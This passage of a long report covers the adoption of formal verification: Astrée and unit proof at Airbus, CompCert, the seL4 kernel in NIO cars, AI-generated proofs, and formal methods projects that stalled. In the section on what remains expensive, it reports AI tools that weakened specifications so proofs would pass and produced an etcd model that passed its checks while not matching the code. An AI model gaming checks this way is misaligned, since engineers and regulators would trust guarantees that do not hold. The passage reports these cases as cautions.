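| high = reading + 2 | 2 to 12 | 2 to 12 |
| low = reading − 2 | −2 to 8 | −2 to 8 |
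| gap = high − low | −6 to 14 | always 4 |
| result = 100 / gap | possible division by zero | always 25 |

The analysis calculates the smallest gap as 2 − 8 = −6 and the largest as 12 − (−2) = 14. Zero lies between them, so the analysis raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because high and low come from the same reading and always differ by 4. The analysis stores each variable's range separately, so it doesn't record this relationship.

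If the program divided by reading − 5 instead, the calculated range would be −5 to 5, and the analysis would raise the same alarm. This alarm would be genuine, because a reading of 5 causes a division by zero. The analysis never misses an error of the kinds it covers, but a person has to examine each alarm to determine whether it is genuine.

A more precise analysis also records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. From high − reading = 2 and reading − low = 2, it can derive high − low = 4, which removes the false alarm. *Proving the Absence of Run-Time Errors in Safety-Critical Avionics Code* (Cousot, 2007) calls this type of analysis the octagon domain.

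Loops raise another problem, because following every pass would be slow, and would take forever for a loop that never ends. If a counter starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass while it is below 1,000, the analysis would find the ranges 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on. After a few passes, a step called widening therefore replaces the range with a much larger one, such as 0 to infinity, which certainly includes every value the counter can take. A second step, called narrowing, then uses the loop's condition to reduce the range to 0 to 1,000. Widening ensures that the analysis finishes even when the program runs forever, as flight-control software is designed to do.

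### Making an undecidable problem manageable

No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it contains a run-time error. If a division by zero is added to the end of an error-free program, the new program has a run-time error exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes.

Astrée's developers dealt with this by designing an analysis that always finishes and never overlooks an error, but may raise false alarms. It is only useful if there are few of them. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10–20% of a program's basic operations, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a web page of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, where researchers developed the tool. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. At an hour each, checking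 them would take an engineer more than half a working year, and a tired engineer might dismiss a real error among them.

The developers reduced the number of false alarms by specialising Astrée for programs that read sensors, calculate commands and send them out in a loop driven by a clock. These programs don't request extra memory while running, and their functions never call themselves. Engineers mostly generate the programs automatically from diagrams, so the same structures recur. When a structure caused false alarms, the developers could add a special method for it to the general ones, such as ranges and octagons. Cousot puts the total number of methods, general and special, at about 20 to 30.

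Digital filters, which smooth noisy sensor readings, are one structure that needed a special method. In one small program on the Astrée page, each new output includes 1.5 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before. If the analysis tracks only that both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, it must allow for their contribution to reach 1.5M + 0.7M = 2.2M. The calculated range more than doubles on every pass and soon exceeds the largest number the computer can store, so the analysis raises an alarm. The filter is actually stable, because the effects of earlier inputs fade. Astrée's method for filters proves that the output stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05, allowing for rounding errors.

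Yes-or-no variables need similar care. A program may record in a variable B whether x is zero, and later divide by x only if B is false. The analysis must track the connection between B and x to prove that the division is safe. But control programs have thousands of these variables, and just 20 of them have over a million possible combinations of values. Astrée therefore tracks such connections only within small groups of variables, which it selects according to what it needs to prove.

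The Astrée project started from scratch in November 2001. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 megabytes of memory on an ordinary 2.8 GHz PC, and it raised no false alarms.

The proof is consistent with Turing's theorem. Astrée still raises false alarms on some programs, and its developers had to extend it before it could handle hand-written software that uses memory in less regular ways. But the A340 result shows that a theorem about all programs is weak evidence about whether engineers can verify the programs they actually write. The same reasoning applies to the undecidable problems in shielding mentioned earlier, although nobody has yet matched this result for a learned controller.

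The model behind the proof was also unusually easy to trust. It consisted of the definition of the C language, some details of the computer and, where needed, ranges for the inputs. The language definition was written by people and anyone can read it, but there is no such definition for physical conditions such as the weather around a distillation column.

### Was Astrée in use in 2004?

The sources seem to disagree about when Airbus started using Astrée. According to the École Normale Supérieure, "operational application" to the A380's flight-control software began at the end of 2004, before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005. But in 2009 Souyris and colleagues, most of whom worked at Airbus, still listed proof of the absence of run-time errors among the techniques "being validated" for future development. In a 2007 paper, Cousot, one of Astrée's creators, described the tool as both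 "now in industrial use" and "progressing towards industrial acceptance".

The most likely explanation is that Airbus used Astrée for years without claiming *certification credit*, which a company gets when an authority accepts a technique's result as meeting one of the standard's verification objectives. Souyris and colleagues name three qualified tools: Caveat and two that calculate upper limits on a program's running time and memory use. Astrée is not among them. They also write that every formal technique Airbus had introduced had earned certification credit. By that measure, Airbus had not yet introduced Astrée in 2009, even if engineers were already running it.

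Brahmi and colleagues (2018) likewise write that Airbus used the tools for analysing running time and memory use "for certification credit", but used Astrée industrially "prior to certification". This suggests that engineers ran Astrée to find errors or rule them out, while reviews, coding rules and tests remained the official evidence.

None of these authors says so explicitly, and "being validated" might instead mean that Airbus had used Astrée on the A380 but had not decided how other projects should use it. Either way, 2004 is a reasonable date for first use but not for certification credit.

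Astrée's role later became more official. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software*, describe a development process that runs Astrée on complete products and uses the result to automate one of the required source code checks. The authority had accepted the plans for software developed this way. That comes close to certification credit, although the presentation does not mention formally qualifying Astrée.

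### What Airbus still could not prove

Unit proof can prove detailed requirements only for small pieces of code, and Astrée, which analyses whole programs, can prove only simple properties. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues wrote that there was no cost-effective industrial technique for proving that whole avionics programs in C met their users' requirements.

The gap matters because functions that are each correct can combine into an incorrect program. Suppose one function returns an altitude in feet and another assumes it is in metres. Each may satisfy its own contract, and the mismatch causes no run-time error, so both kinds of proof would succeed. Souyris and colleagues were working on "integration proof", which would verify a function together with all the functions it calls. They did not try to extend this to the whole program because they wanted the tool to keep proving most properties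 automatically.

In 2018 the position was only somewhat better. Brahmi and colleagues wrote that completely formal development was "still not quite tractable" for most avionics software. Their new process let engineers choose between proofs and tests for each function. They aimed to cut the cost of detailed design and unit verification by 75% and expected a 50% cut on the first two projects, but they had no definite measurements yet.

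The 2020 presentation gives figures from about two years of use. About 60 developers, across all three of Airbus's new avionics software projects, followed the process. They had written 3,315 functions in C and proved 98.5% of them, leaving about 50 to be tested. About 10% of the functions needed a hand-written loop invariant, and 2.3% needed an engineer to finish some of the proofs. The developers tested the 230 assembly routines because unit proof works only for C. New developers took a 12-day course, whereas the 1999 team had thought a week was enough for Caveat alone. The process had become mandatory for all new avionics software that Airbus develops itself.

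These are Airbus's own figures, and the company had invested heavily in the process. The 98.5% is the share of functions proved against their detailed contracts, not the share of the software's requirements proved. The high-level requirements were not formal, so engineers still tested whether the complete program met them. Some testing would be needed anyway, because it also reveals faults in new hardware.

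A compiler bug could also invalidate the proofs, because engineers prove properties of the C source code, but the aircraft's computer runs machine code compiled from it. CompCert addresses this problem with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. Airbus was moving this compiler into operational projects in 2018.

In early 2026 CompCert was qualified for a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft, according to an announcement by its supplier, AbsInt, published in Aerospace Innovations as *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026). AbsInt says this is the first time that developers of critical avionics software can claim certification credit for using a compiler. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues had named the redesign of ATR's computer as one of the next large projects for their process.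 The qualification suggests that the process has continued to spread, although the announcement concerns only the compiler.

The Airbus case gives mixed support to the infeasibility explanation. Airbus has found proofs practical for small functions and for simple properties of large programs, and uses them routinely for both. But something like the infeasibility explanation has held since at least 2009 for the stronger goal of proving that a whole program meets its requirements, even though Airbus has experienced staff, mature tools and a strong financial incentive.

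### Two ways of measuring the lag

How long adoption took depends heavily on where one starts counting:

| | Unit proof | Astrée |
|---|---|---|
| Theory published | 1969 | 1977 |
| Full-size demonstration | Reported in 1999 | November 2003 |
| First industrial use | 2002 | End of 2004 |
| From theory to use | 33 years | 27 years |
| From demonstration to use | About 3 years | About 1 year |

A full-size demonstration is the first success on a system of the size and kind that industry uses. Astrée's was clearly the analysis of the A340 software. The 1999 experiment on real onboard code qualifies for unit proof, even though it covered only a few modules, because the relevant size there is a single function. The experiment took place somewhat before its publication, which would add a little to the three years.

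The adoption-lag explanation is about the delay between a method becoming workable and being used, so the shorter figures are the relevant ones. Most of the 27 or 33 years passed before anyone had shown that the method could handle real flight software. Researchers first had to automate the proofs, find precise enough ways to approximate a program's behaviour, and wait for faster computers. No working tool for applying abstract interpretation to flight software existed in 1985, so an engineer who did not use the method then was not slow to adopt it.

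The lags were also short because the circumstances were favourable. Airbus engineers took part in the 1999 experiment and set the conditions for the tool themselves, and Astrée's developers tailored it to the company's programs. In both cases the future user was involved before the demonstration, so there was no need to convince an outsider afterwards. Both techniques also succeeded, whereas one that was convincingly demonstrated but never used would have no second lag to put in the table.

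The lag also depends on what counts as use. If "use" means a place in Airbus's standard process, Astrée's lag after the demonstration grows from one year to about 14, because that process came into use around 2017. CompCert took even longer by a comparable measure. Brahmi and colleagues cite experiments with it on flight-control software from 2011 and 2012, and certification credit became available only in 2026. Once a method works at full size, engineers who want it can start using it within a few years, but a regulator can take well over a decade to accept its results as evidence.

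## The seL4 kernel: from proof to production cars

On 29 July 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires, according to the seL4 project's history. In September 2024, the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of a car with software built on seL4. That 15-year gap is far longer than the one to three years Airbus took to start using its proof tools once they worked on real flight software. The price of the proof explains little of the delay, because the developers had released the kernel and its proofs as open-source software years before the car appeared.

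### What a kernel does

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. It gives each program its own memory, divides processor time among them and passes messages between them. As long as the kernel works correctly, a faulty music player in a car can't overwrite the memory of the program that controls the door locks. A bug in the kernel can remove that protection from every program.

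seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers left out everything that doesn't need full privileges. Even the drivers that operate most hardware devices run as ordinary programs. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a notation that corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions.

### What the 2009 proof established

In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved the kernel's functional correctness, meaning that its C code always behaves as its specification allows. They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do and produced a more detailed one of how to do it. They then proved that the code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one. They wrote the proof by hand, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

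The scheduler, which picks the next program to run, shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any program that is ready, or none. The detailed specification adds priorities. Suppose a high-priority brake monitor and a low-priority music player are both ready, while a third program is waiting for a message. Code that picked the waiting program would break both specifications, while code that picked the music player would break only the detailed one.

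The proof relies on a relation R, which holds between a state σ of the specification and a state s of the code when the two represent the same situation. Klein and colleagues proved that, for every operation,

if R(σ, s) holds and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the code and the specification start in matching states, they still match after every operation, so every possible run of the code corresponds to a run that the specification allows. The proof covers any behaviour by the programs running on the kernel, including deliberate attacks. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, gets stuck in an infinite loop or follows a pointer to an object that isn't there.

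Klein and colleagues made the substantial assumption that the hardware, the C compiler and the assembly code were correct. They also left out the management of caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of data) and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The proof applied to one processor core and one type of Arm chip.

As with Airbus's contracts, the proof can't show that the specification is right. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the abstract specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about, and that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs.

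### How much work it took

The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into research, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, or about 680 lines for each person-year spent on the proof of seL4 itself.

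Klein and colleagues expected that, with the tools in place, proving a similar kernel correct would take only 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel. That total was about twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel of the same size with no proof. This was a forecast by the people who had developed the method.

Most of the effort went into invariants, which must hold after every kernel operation. There were more than 150, such as "every back link in this list points to the right item". A change to one part could break an invariant that many other parts relied on, so the effort a change took depended less on its size than on what it affected. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. A new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to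 re-prove.

In return, the proof found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and early work on a version for another processor. Many of the 144 were simple typing mistakes, but a large number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The kernel was also fast. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that sending a message took 227 processor cycles on seL4, against 206 on a comparable kernel without a proof. An attempt to verify a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s had made the kernel about ten times slower and completed only a fifth of the proofs.

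### What later proofs added

The researchers later proved three more properties. *Integrity* means a program can't change data without authorisation, and *confidentiality* means it can't learn information without authorisation. *Binary correctness* means the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Each proof covers particular versions of the kernel. The table combines the seL4 project's list of *Verified Configurations* with announcements by Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs.

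| Processor type and reference hardware | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (Tegra X2) | Since 2024 | Since 2025 | Since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

These proofs still leave out the start-up code and the hardware that controls which memory a device can access. They also don't rule out a program inferring secrets from how long operations take. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, the project's annual conference, researchers at UNSW Sydney gave an update on verifying protection against these timing leaks. Proofs for the kernel's real-time scheduling features, which guarantee programs a share of processor time, reached the C code on RISC-V only in June 2026.

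### A helicopter and a truck

DARPA used seL4 in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that tested whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Professional attackers had the source code and six weeks to break in. At the start they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

The programme's main aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In the second of three 18-month phases, engineers ran seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and used the kernel to separate security-critical software, including the software that communicated with the ground, from unverified software running on Linux, an ordinary operating system.

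The attackers then received full control of the Linux part. After six weeks they had not broken out of it or disrupted the flight systems, and the safety pilot had noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. *Successes in Deployed Verified Software* (Andronick, 2019) reports that an autonomous US Army truck also resisted attacks after engineers rebuilt its software on seL4.

This demonstrated at full scale that engineers could use a verified kernel in existing vehicles. It is weaker evidence for the value of the proof itself, because dividing the software into isolated parts was also a large improvement, and an unverified kernel with the same division might have survived the six weeks too. DARPA would have needed a second helicopter with the same design and an unverified microkernel to separate the two effects.

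In the final phase, the engineers added a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the helicopter inside a set area. They proved the monitor's software functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. This design is close to the run-time assurance described earlier, but the proof Fisher and colleagues describe is about the software and does not show that the helicopter can always turn back in time.

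### Who was using it by 2019

Andronick, who worked on the original proof, wrote in 2019 that uptake of seL4 had grown over the previous five years. She lists its use by Boeing and Rockwell Collins in aviation, and its use in a small satellite from UNSW, a military helmet, an encryption product from the security company Penten and a data-distribution product from RTI.

The list mixes commercial products with research vehicles and software platforms that others might build on, and it gives no unit numbers, so it shows the variety of seL4's uses more than the scale of its deployment. Some of the projects also depended on DARPA grants meant to create a market for seL4. Government-funded projects can show that adoption is possible, but private demand may be much smaller.

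### What NIO ships

NIO, by contrast, put seL4 into a mass-market product. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes SkyOS-M, the seL4-based member of NIO's family of operating systems. It entered mass production in September 2024 in the L60, a car from NIO's ONVO brand. At that point it handled body control, which typically means functions such as doors, windows and lights. Qu lists safety certification of SkyOS-M's core services as future work.

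Qu also reports more than 600,000 vehicles with SkyOS, but this is not the number of cars with seL4. Other members of the SkyOS family had been shipping since 2022, and the seL4-based one had been in production for only about a month.

Qu does not name the kernel configuration in the L60, so outsiders can't check whether the proofs cover it. The proofs probably did not cover it fully at launch. A 64-bit Arm chip is a reasonable guess for a new car, and in September 2024 the proof for that processor type covered functional correctness but not yet integrity or confidentiality. The kernel's developers had also proved nothing about versions in which one kernel manages several processor cores, a setup car computers often need.

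Small differences in configuration can matter. Versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 of seL4 had a bug that could crash the whole system, but only on Arm chips with several cores and support for virtual machines. No proof covered that combination. The proofs that earned seL4 its reputation don't guarantee that an unverified configuration is correct, though it may well have fewer bugs than a kernel that nobody has tried to prove correct, because it shares much of its code with the verified ones.

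The guarantee would be limited even in a fully verified configuration. NIO had to write its own services for files, networks, devices and memory, and Qu doesn't mention proofs for any of them. The kernel can stop a faulty file service from corrupting another program's memory, but it can't make the service return the right file. NIO protects against such failures conventionally, with four levels of monitoring and three of recovery.

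### Why adoption took so long

Moving to seL4 means redesigning a system, because a microkernel provides few of the services programmers expect from an operating system. NIO's team began with two or three people in 2021–22 and had about 40 by 2024. If it grew steadily over two years, it put in around 40 person-years, twice the effort of the original proof, including the proof's tools. Qu describes a continuing shortage of developers with microkernel experience. The redesign effort and the shortage both fit the adoption-lag explanation well.

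Ports to new hardware were another obstacle. Researchers told the seL4 Summit (2025) that when their project to extend the proofs began, seL4 ran on 29 platforms but the proofs held for only 5. The kernel also had more than 120 configuration options. The proofs depended on details such as the memory addresses of devices, so even a simple change required a verification expert. A company that chose its chip before its kernel would probably have found that no proof applied. The DARPA-funded project has been reducing the proofs' dependence on such details. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes this work.

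Buyers also had no obligation to ask for a proof. Tony Hoare, whose 1969 logic underlies these methods, had expected fear of lawsuits to push companies towards verified software. According to Andronick, Hoare later explained that this didn't happen because a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed state-of-the-art practice, which did not include proof. Fisher and colleagues point out that society has rarely held software authors responsible for flaws in their code.

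Organisers of a panel at the 2026 summit described the result as a deadlock in which companies won't invest in the technology without a market, the market won't grow until authorities require proofs, and authorities won't require proofs until the technology matures.

European rules may ease this. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Early drafts of its standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. A company with a proved kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors, so the proof would have added to its costs without replacing any other required evidence. Airbus had avoided this problem by insisting that proofs replace tests. Andronick, who works for Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation and so has an interest in the outcome, told the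 2026 summit that the drafters had accepted three additions under which proofs count as ways to reduce security risks. The standard was not yet final.

Andronick emphasizes other factors that helped seL4 spread. The kernel was fast, and its developers worked with companies to rebuild real systems on it. Open-sourcing it let engineers experiment before committing to a redesign. Above all, operating-system and proof experts worked in one team, on the same floor if possible, and discussed every change together. This account convincingly explains how the group produced a kernel that people wanted to use. It explains less about why most potential users waited, because it describes one successful group without comparing it to similar groups that failed.

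Some of the delay may also have arisen because carmakers could use QNX, an older commercial microkernel from BlackBerry, instead. More than 275 million cars run QNX, according to the 2026 summit abstracts. It has no comparable published proof, but carmakers evidently find it good enough. NIO did prefer seL4, though its reasons included performance and reliability as well as formal verification.

Infeasibility explains little about the adoption of the 2009 version of the kernel, since the proof already existed and was later free to download. It explains more about the features users wanted next. In 2019 Andronick listed multicore systems and protection against timing leaks among the open research problems, and researchers were still working on both in 2026.

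### What AI has made cheap

Until recently, nearly all proofs of this kind depended on scarce experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make proofs cheaper because writing them suits language models unusually well. A model may produce nonsense, but a small, trustworthy checking program rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again.

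Within a year, Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the formal-methods company Theorem, according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is about 900 times the length of the 2009 seL4 proof.

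Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though, and the properties were narrower than seL4's. People had specified everything the seL4 kernel should do, whereas Claude proved only that certain programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a model of one processor type and of Linux.

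The specifications took little work to write because most of their content already existed in the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude's task was to prove for every input below the size limit what the tests had checked only for some.

Stronger properties can also be proved when someone has already specified the correct behaviour. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

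Other groups have obtained similar results:

- Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the compiled code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) contrasts those lines with the 26,000 that people wrote, a ratio of 250 to 1.
- The security company Zellic and its partner V12 proved how a complete Linux program behaves on an ordinary PC processor, down to its machine code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that they combined leading AI models with expert guidance.

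Researchers have also tried AI on seL4's own proofs. One system, which combines a fine-tuned language model with Isabelle's conventional tools, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. The share of the original work that AI could have saved may be smaller, because the benchmark supplies theorems that people had already formulated, whereas much of the effort in 2009 went into discovering which invariants to prove. seL4's proofs are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. However, the later results on compiled code suggest that the strongest models can now handle much larger tasks than single theorems.

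The cost of routine re-proving will probably fall before seL4's other costs. When an engineer changes a memory address or adds a simple operation, the specification hardly changes and the old proof is a good guide to the new one. If AI can update these proofs reliably, a port may no longer need a verification expert, and a company like NIO could ask for a proof of the configuration it actually ships.

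### What remains expensive

Someone still has to choose the right specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a researcher who asked an AI tool to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became vacuously true, and a proof checker would accept it.

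Models of existing software can go wrong in the same way. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements a well-known algorithm. Claude's description passed every check, but it resembled the one in the algorithm's original paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to emphasise what AI can't do alone. They also write that seL4 took years of expert specification work before any proof mattered, which differs from Klein and colleagues' account. They report that the abstract specification took about four person-months, roughly 3% of the time spent on the kernel's own proof. Another two person-years went into a prototype, from which a program generated the detailed specification.

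The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one, and around half of these changes corrected bugs in the design. The team learned what to specify partly from failed proof attempts. An AI system could report such failures much faster, but it could also weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. People would therefore have to review each change, which requires some of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. One set of AI tools for building systems on seL4 therefore includes fixed points at which people check the design and the properties, according to the 2026 summit abstracts.

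Device drivers are even harder to verify, because a proof that a driver works requires a description of the device it operates. Engineers usually take that description from the manufacturer's datasheet, but Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney told the summit that datasheets are often incomplete or wrong. His team instead derives its descriptions from the circuit design. It can do this because it has its own open-source chip, whereas most companies buy chips whose designs they can't see.

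## Formal methods that stalled or stayed in a niche

Some formal methods worked on real industrial software, but their users later stopped using them, or nobody else adopted them. These cases are harder to find than well-documented successes such as Airbus's proof tools and the seL4 kernel, partly because companies rarely publish papers about techniques they have dropped.

Jones and Thomas (2022) describe several British examples in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*. Cliff Jones helped develop one of the methods, VDM, and Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis, which built software with formal methods. Both consider formal methods essential for high-quality software, but they aimed to be frank about the drawbacks. They chose projects that they or their colleagues knew at first hand.

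### A prize-winning project that left little trace

IBM's Customer Information Control System (CICS) processes transactions for banks and retailers. By 1988 it had well over half a million lines of code. In 1981 IBM's laboratory in Hursley, England, signed a contract with Oxford University to help its engineers specify parts of CICS in Z, a mathematical notation that the Oxford researchers were still developing.

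A Z specification describes an operation by relating the state before it to the state after it. For a withdrawal from a bank account, the core of the specification might be

balance′ = balance − amount, provided that amount ≤ balance,

where balance′ is the balance afterwards. This leaves the programmer free to choose how to carry out the withdrawal. But whoever writes the condition has to notice that it excludes withdrawals larger than the balance, and decide what should happen then. A description in English can easily skip that case.

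The collaboration lasted until 1993. A comparison of two development methods on one version of CICS indicated that engineers using Z found more problems early and had fewer overall. IBM did not publish the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the benefit was. IBM and Oxford received a Queen's Award for Technological Achievement in 1992.

When some of the participants met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Steve King, who had worked on the project at Oxford, blame staff changes. Z did not have quite enough supporters inside IBM, some of them changed jobs, and less sympathetic managers chose the methods for later releases. One fairly senior manager had replied "I hate mathematics" when told that Z was just mathematical notation. Training had not created a large group of users either. IBM's German laboratory had sent most of its active programmers on a VDM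 course, roughly in project groups, while Hursley let individuals enrol more or less at random.

This explanation comes from people who believed in the method and is probably incomplete. If Z had clearly saved a lot of money on such an important product, even a hostile manager would have found Z hard to drop. The savings may have been modest, or nobody may have measured them well enough to convince the next manager.

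Something similar happened at Standard Telephones and Cables (STC), which hired Jones as a consultant in 1980 and trained more than 200 engineers in VDM within two or three years. After a change of management, two of the instructors left for Praxis, taking their expertise and a European Commission contract with them.

### A success that brought no further orders

The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked Praxis to show that formal methods were practical by building Tokeneer, an experimental system to control access to a secure area. Praxis specified it in Z and wrote it in SPARK, a programming language with proof tools. Jones and Thomas report that the NSA could not find any faults and called the team's productivity the highest it had experienced. Praxis also trained two NSA interns to extend the system.

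Yet Tokeneer led neither to sales of the SPARK tools nor to further NSA projects. Jones and Thomas don't know why, and write only that "somehow" it didn't. The method had passed its technical test, so the obstacle was probably demand. The NSA may have been impressed by the experiment without having a product that needed the same treatment.

### When the method itself was the problem

*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience*, by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, describes a technical failure at Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company. In one of the company's earliest experiments with formal methods, engineers tried to specify a small real-time operating system in the RAISE language. They found the language too complex, and its tools could check grammar and data types but not help develop or manage proofs.

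Rockwell Collins then tried a different tool, PVS, on the internal code of a microprocessor. To test the method, the company planted two very subtle errors, and the researchers doing the proofs found both. The work took more than 300 hours per processor instruction, partly because everyone was still learning. On the next processor, the team proved 54 of 80 instructions correct with much less effort. If the company had stopped after RAISE, its experience would have looked like evidence that formal methods could not work there.

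The cost of a proof can also depend on when the work starts. Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, and the regulator insisted on formal verification. The American supplier had written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification, so a British team had to translate the design documents into mathematics afterwards. The analysis lasted from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, or about £70 a line. In a review, the operator, Nuclear Electric, blamed the high cost largely on the manual translation. Anyone trying to prove the safety of a learned controller would face the same problem if its developers had never written down its constraints, as was the case at the chiller plants.

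Of the projects that ended or failed to spread, only the RAISE experiment clearly failed for technical reasons. CICS and STC lost staff and management support, while Tokeneer lacked customers. A general shortage of research money probably doesn't explain these outcomes, because the British government's Alvey programme spent £350 million on advanced computing between 1983 and 1987, with formal methods among its priorities. Its director thought that bringing formal methods into industry would have economic consequences comparable to those of the transformation of civil engineering a century earlier.

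However, these cases may understate the role of technical failure. Jones and Thomas chose them from personal experience, and advocates of a method may notice a manager's hostility more readily than the method's weaknesses.

### Twenty years in a niche

Praxis, whose critical-systems business became part of Altran UK, kept using formal methods on commercial projects. For an information system for controllers at London's five airports, it wrote a VDM specification before it had won the contract. Writing it raised more than 100 questions for the customer, the air traffic service NATS. Praxis's price for the system exceeded its annual turnover, but the company was confident enough to promise to fix major faults free for five years. The system failed so rarely that NATS had to ask Praxis to retrain NATS staff to restart it.

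Altran continued to offer warranties, and Matthews, one of its engineers, counted three claims in more than 20 years, one of them cosmetic. Customers lost the warranty if they changed the software, so this record is less remarkable than it sounds. Still, a supplier that expected many faults would probably not keep offering warranties.

In *Formal verification: will the seedling ever flower?*, White, Matthews and Chapman (2017) review 20 years of this work. They call formal techniques a "proven solution" but admit that the techniques' impact remains within an industrial niche and that the wider software industry resists them. The review comes from a company that sold the technique, so the admission is more persuasive than the praise.

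Jones and Thomas give some commercial reasons. Formal projects need considerable work before the customer sees any benefit, and customers were nervous about them. Some companies also feared setting a precedent. NATS ordered a later system built with SPARK even though someone at a meeting had objected that if the regulator saw formal proofs once, it might always demand them.

The Ministry of Defence tried to create demand for formal methods through regulation. Its 1989 draft standard required formal specification and verification for safety-critical software. Several defence companies lobbied against it, but the requirement entered an interim standard in 1991 and a full one in 1997. The third version instead recommended civil standards such as DO-178. Major European companies have also repeatedly blocked attempts to make formal methods compulsory for software at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity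 level. The lack of a standard requiring formal methods therefore can't explain all the resistance, because some companies worked to prevent such a requirement.

If formal methods were only lagging and about to catch on, they should have spread further outside their niche after two decades. Substitution is a better explanation for most of the software industry, where ordinary testing and later repairs are good enough. But formal safe RL would still count as adopted if it found only a niche like Altran's, with customers who fear failure and will pay to avoid it.

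### What 62 projects reported

Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 62 industrial projects between November 2007 and December 2008. They found the projects through published papers, mailing lists and personal contacts, and sent open invitations to research and industrial communities. People who had worked on the projects supplied the data for 56 of them, and the researchers took the data for the other six from the literature. The largest groups were in transport and finance.

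| Effect of formal methods | Better | Worse | No effect or no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Cost | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Quality | 92% | 0% | 8% |

The most striking figure, the one for quality, records the participants' own judgement. One respondent supposed that maintenance costs had fallen drastically, but added that this relied on an assumed fault rate for conventional software. For time and cost, more than half the projects reported no effect or had no data, and the table combines these two answers.

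The cost figure deserves particular caution. *Verification and Formal Methods* (2009), an earlier draft by the same team covering 54 projects, had hardly any cost data and reported slightly more cost increases than reductions. The eight projects added later can't account for a change this large, so the team must also have gathered or reclassified other answers.

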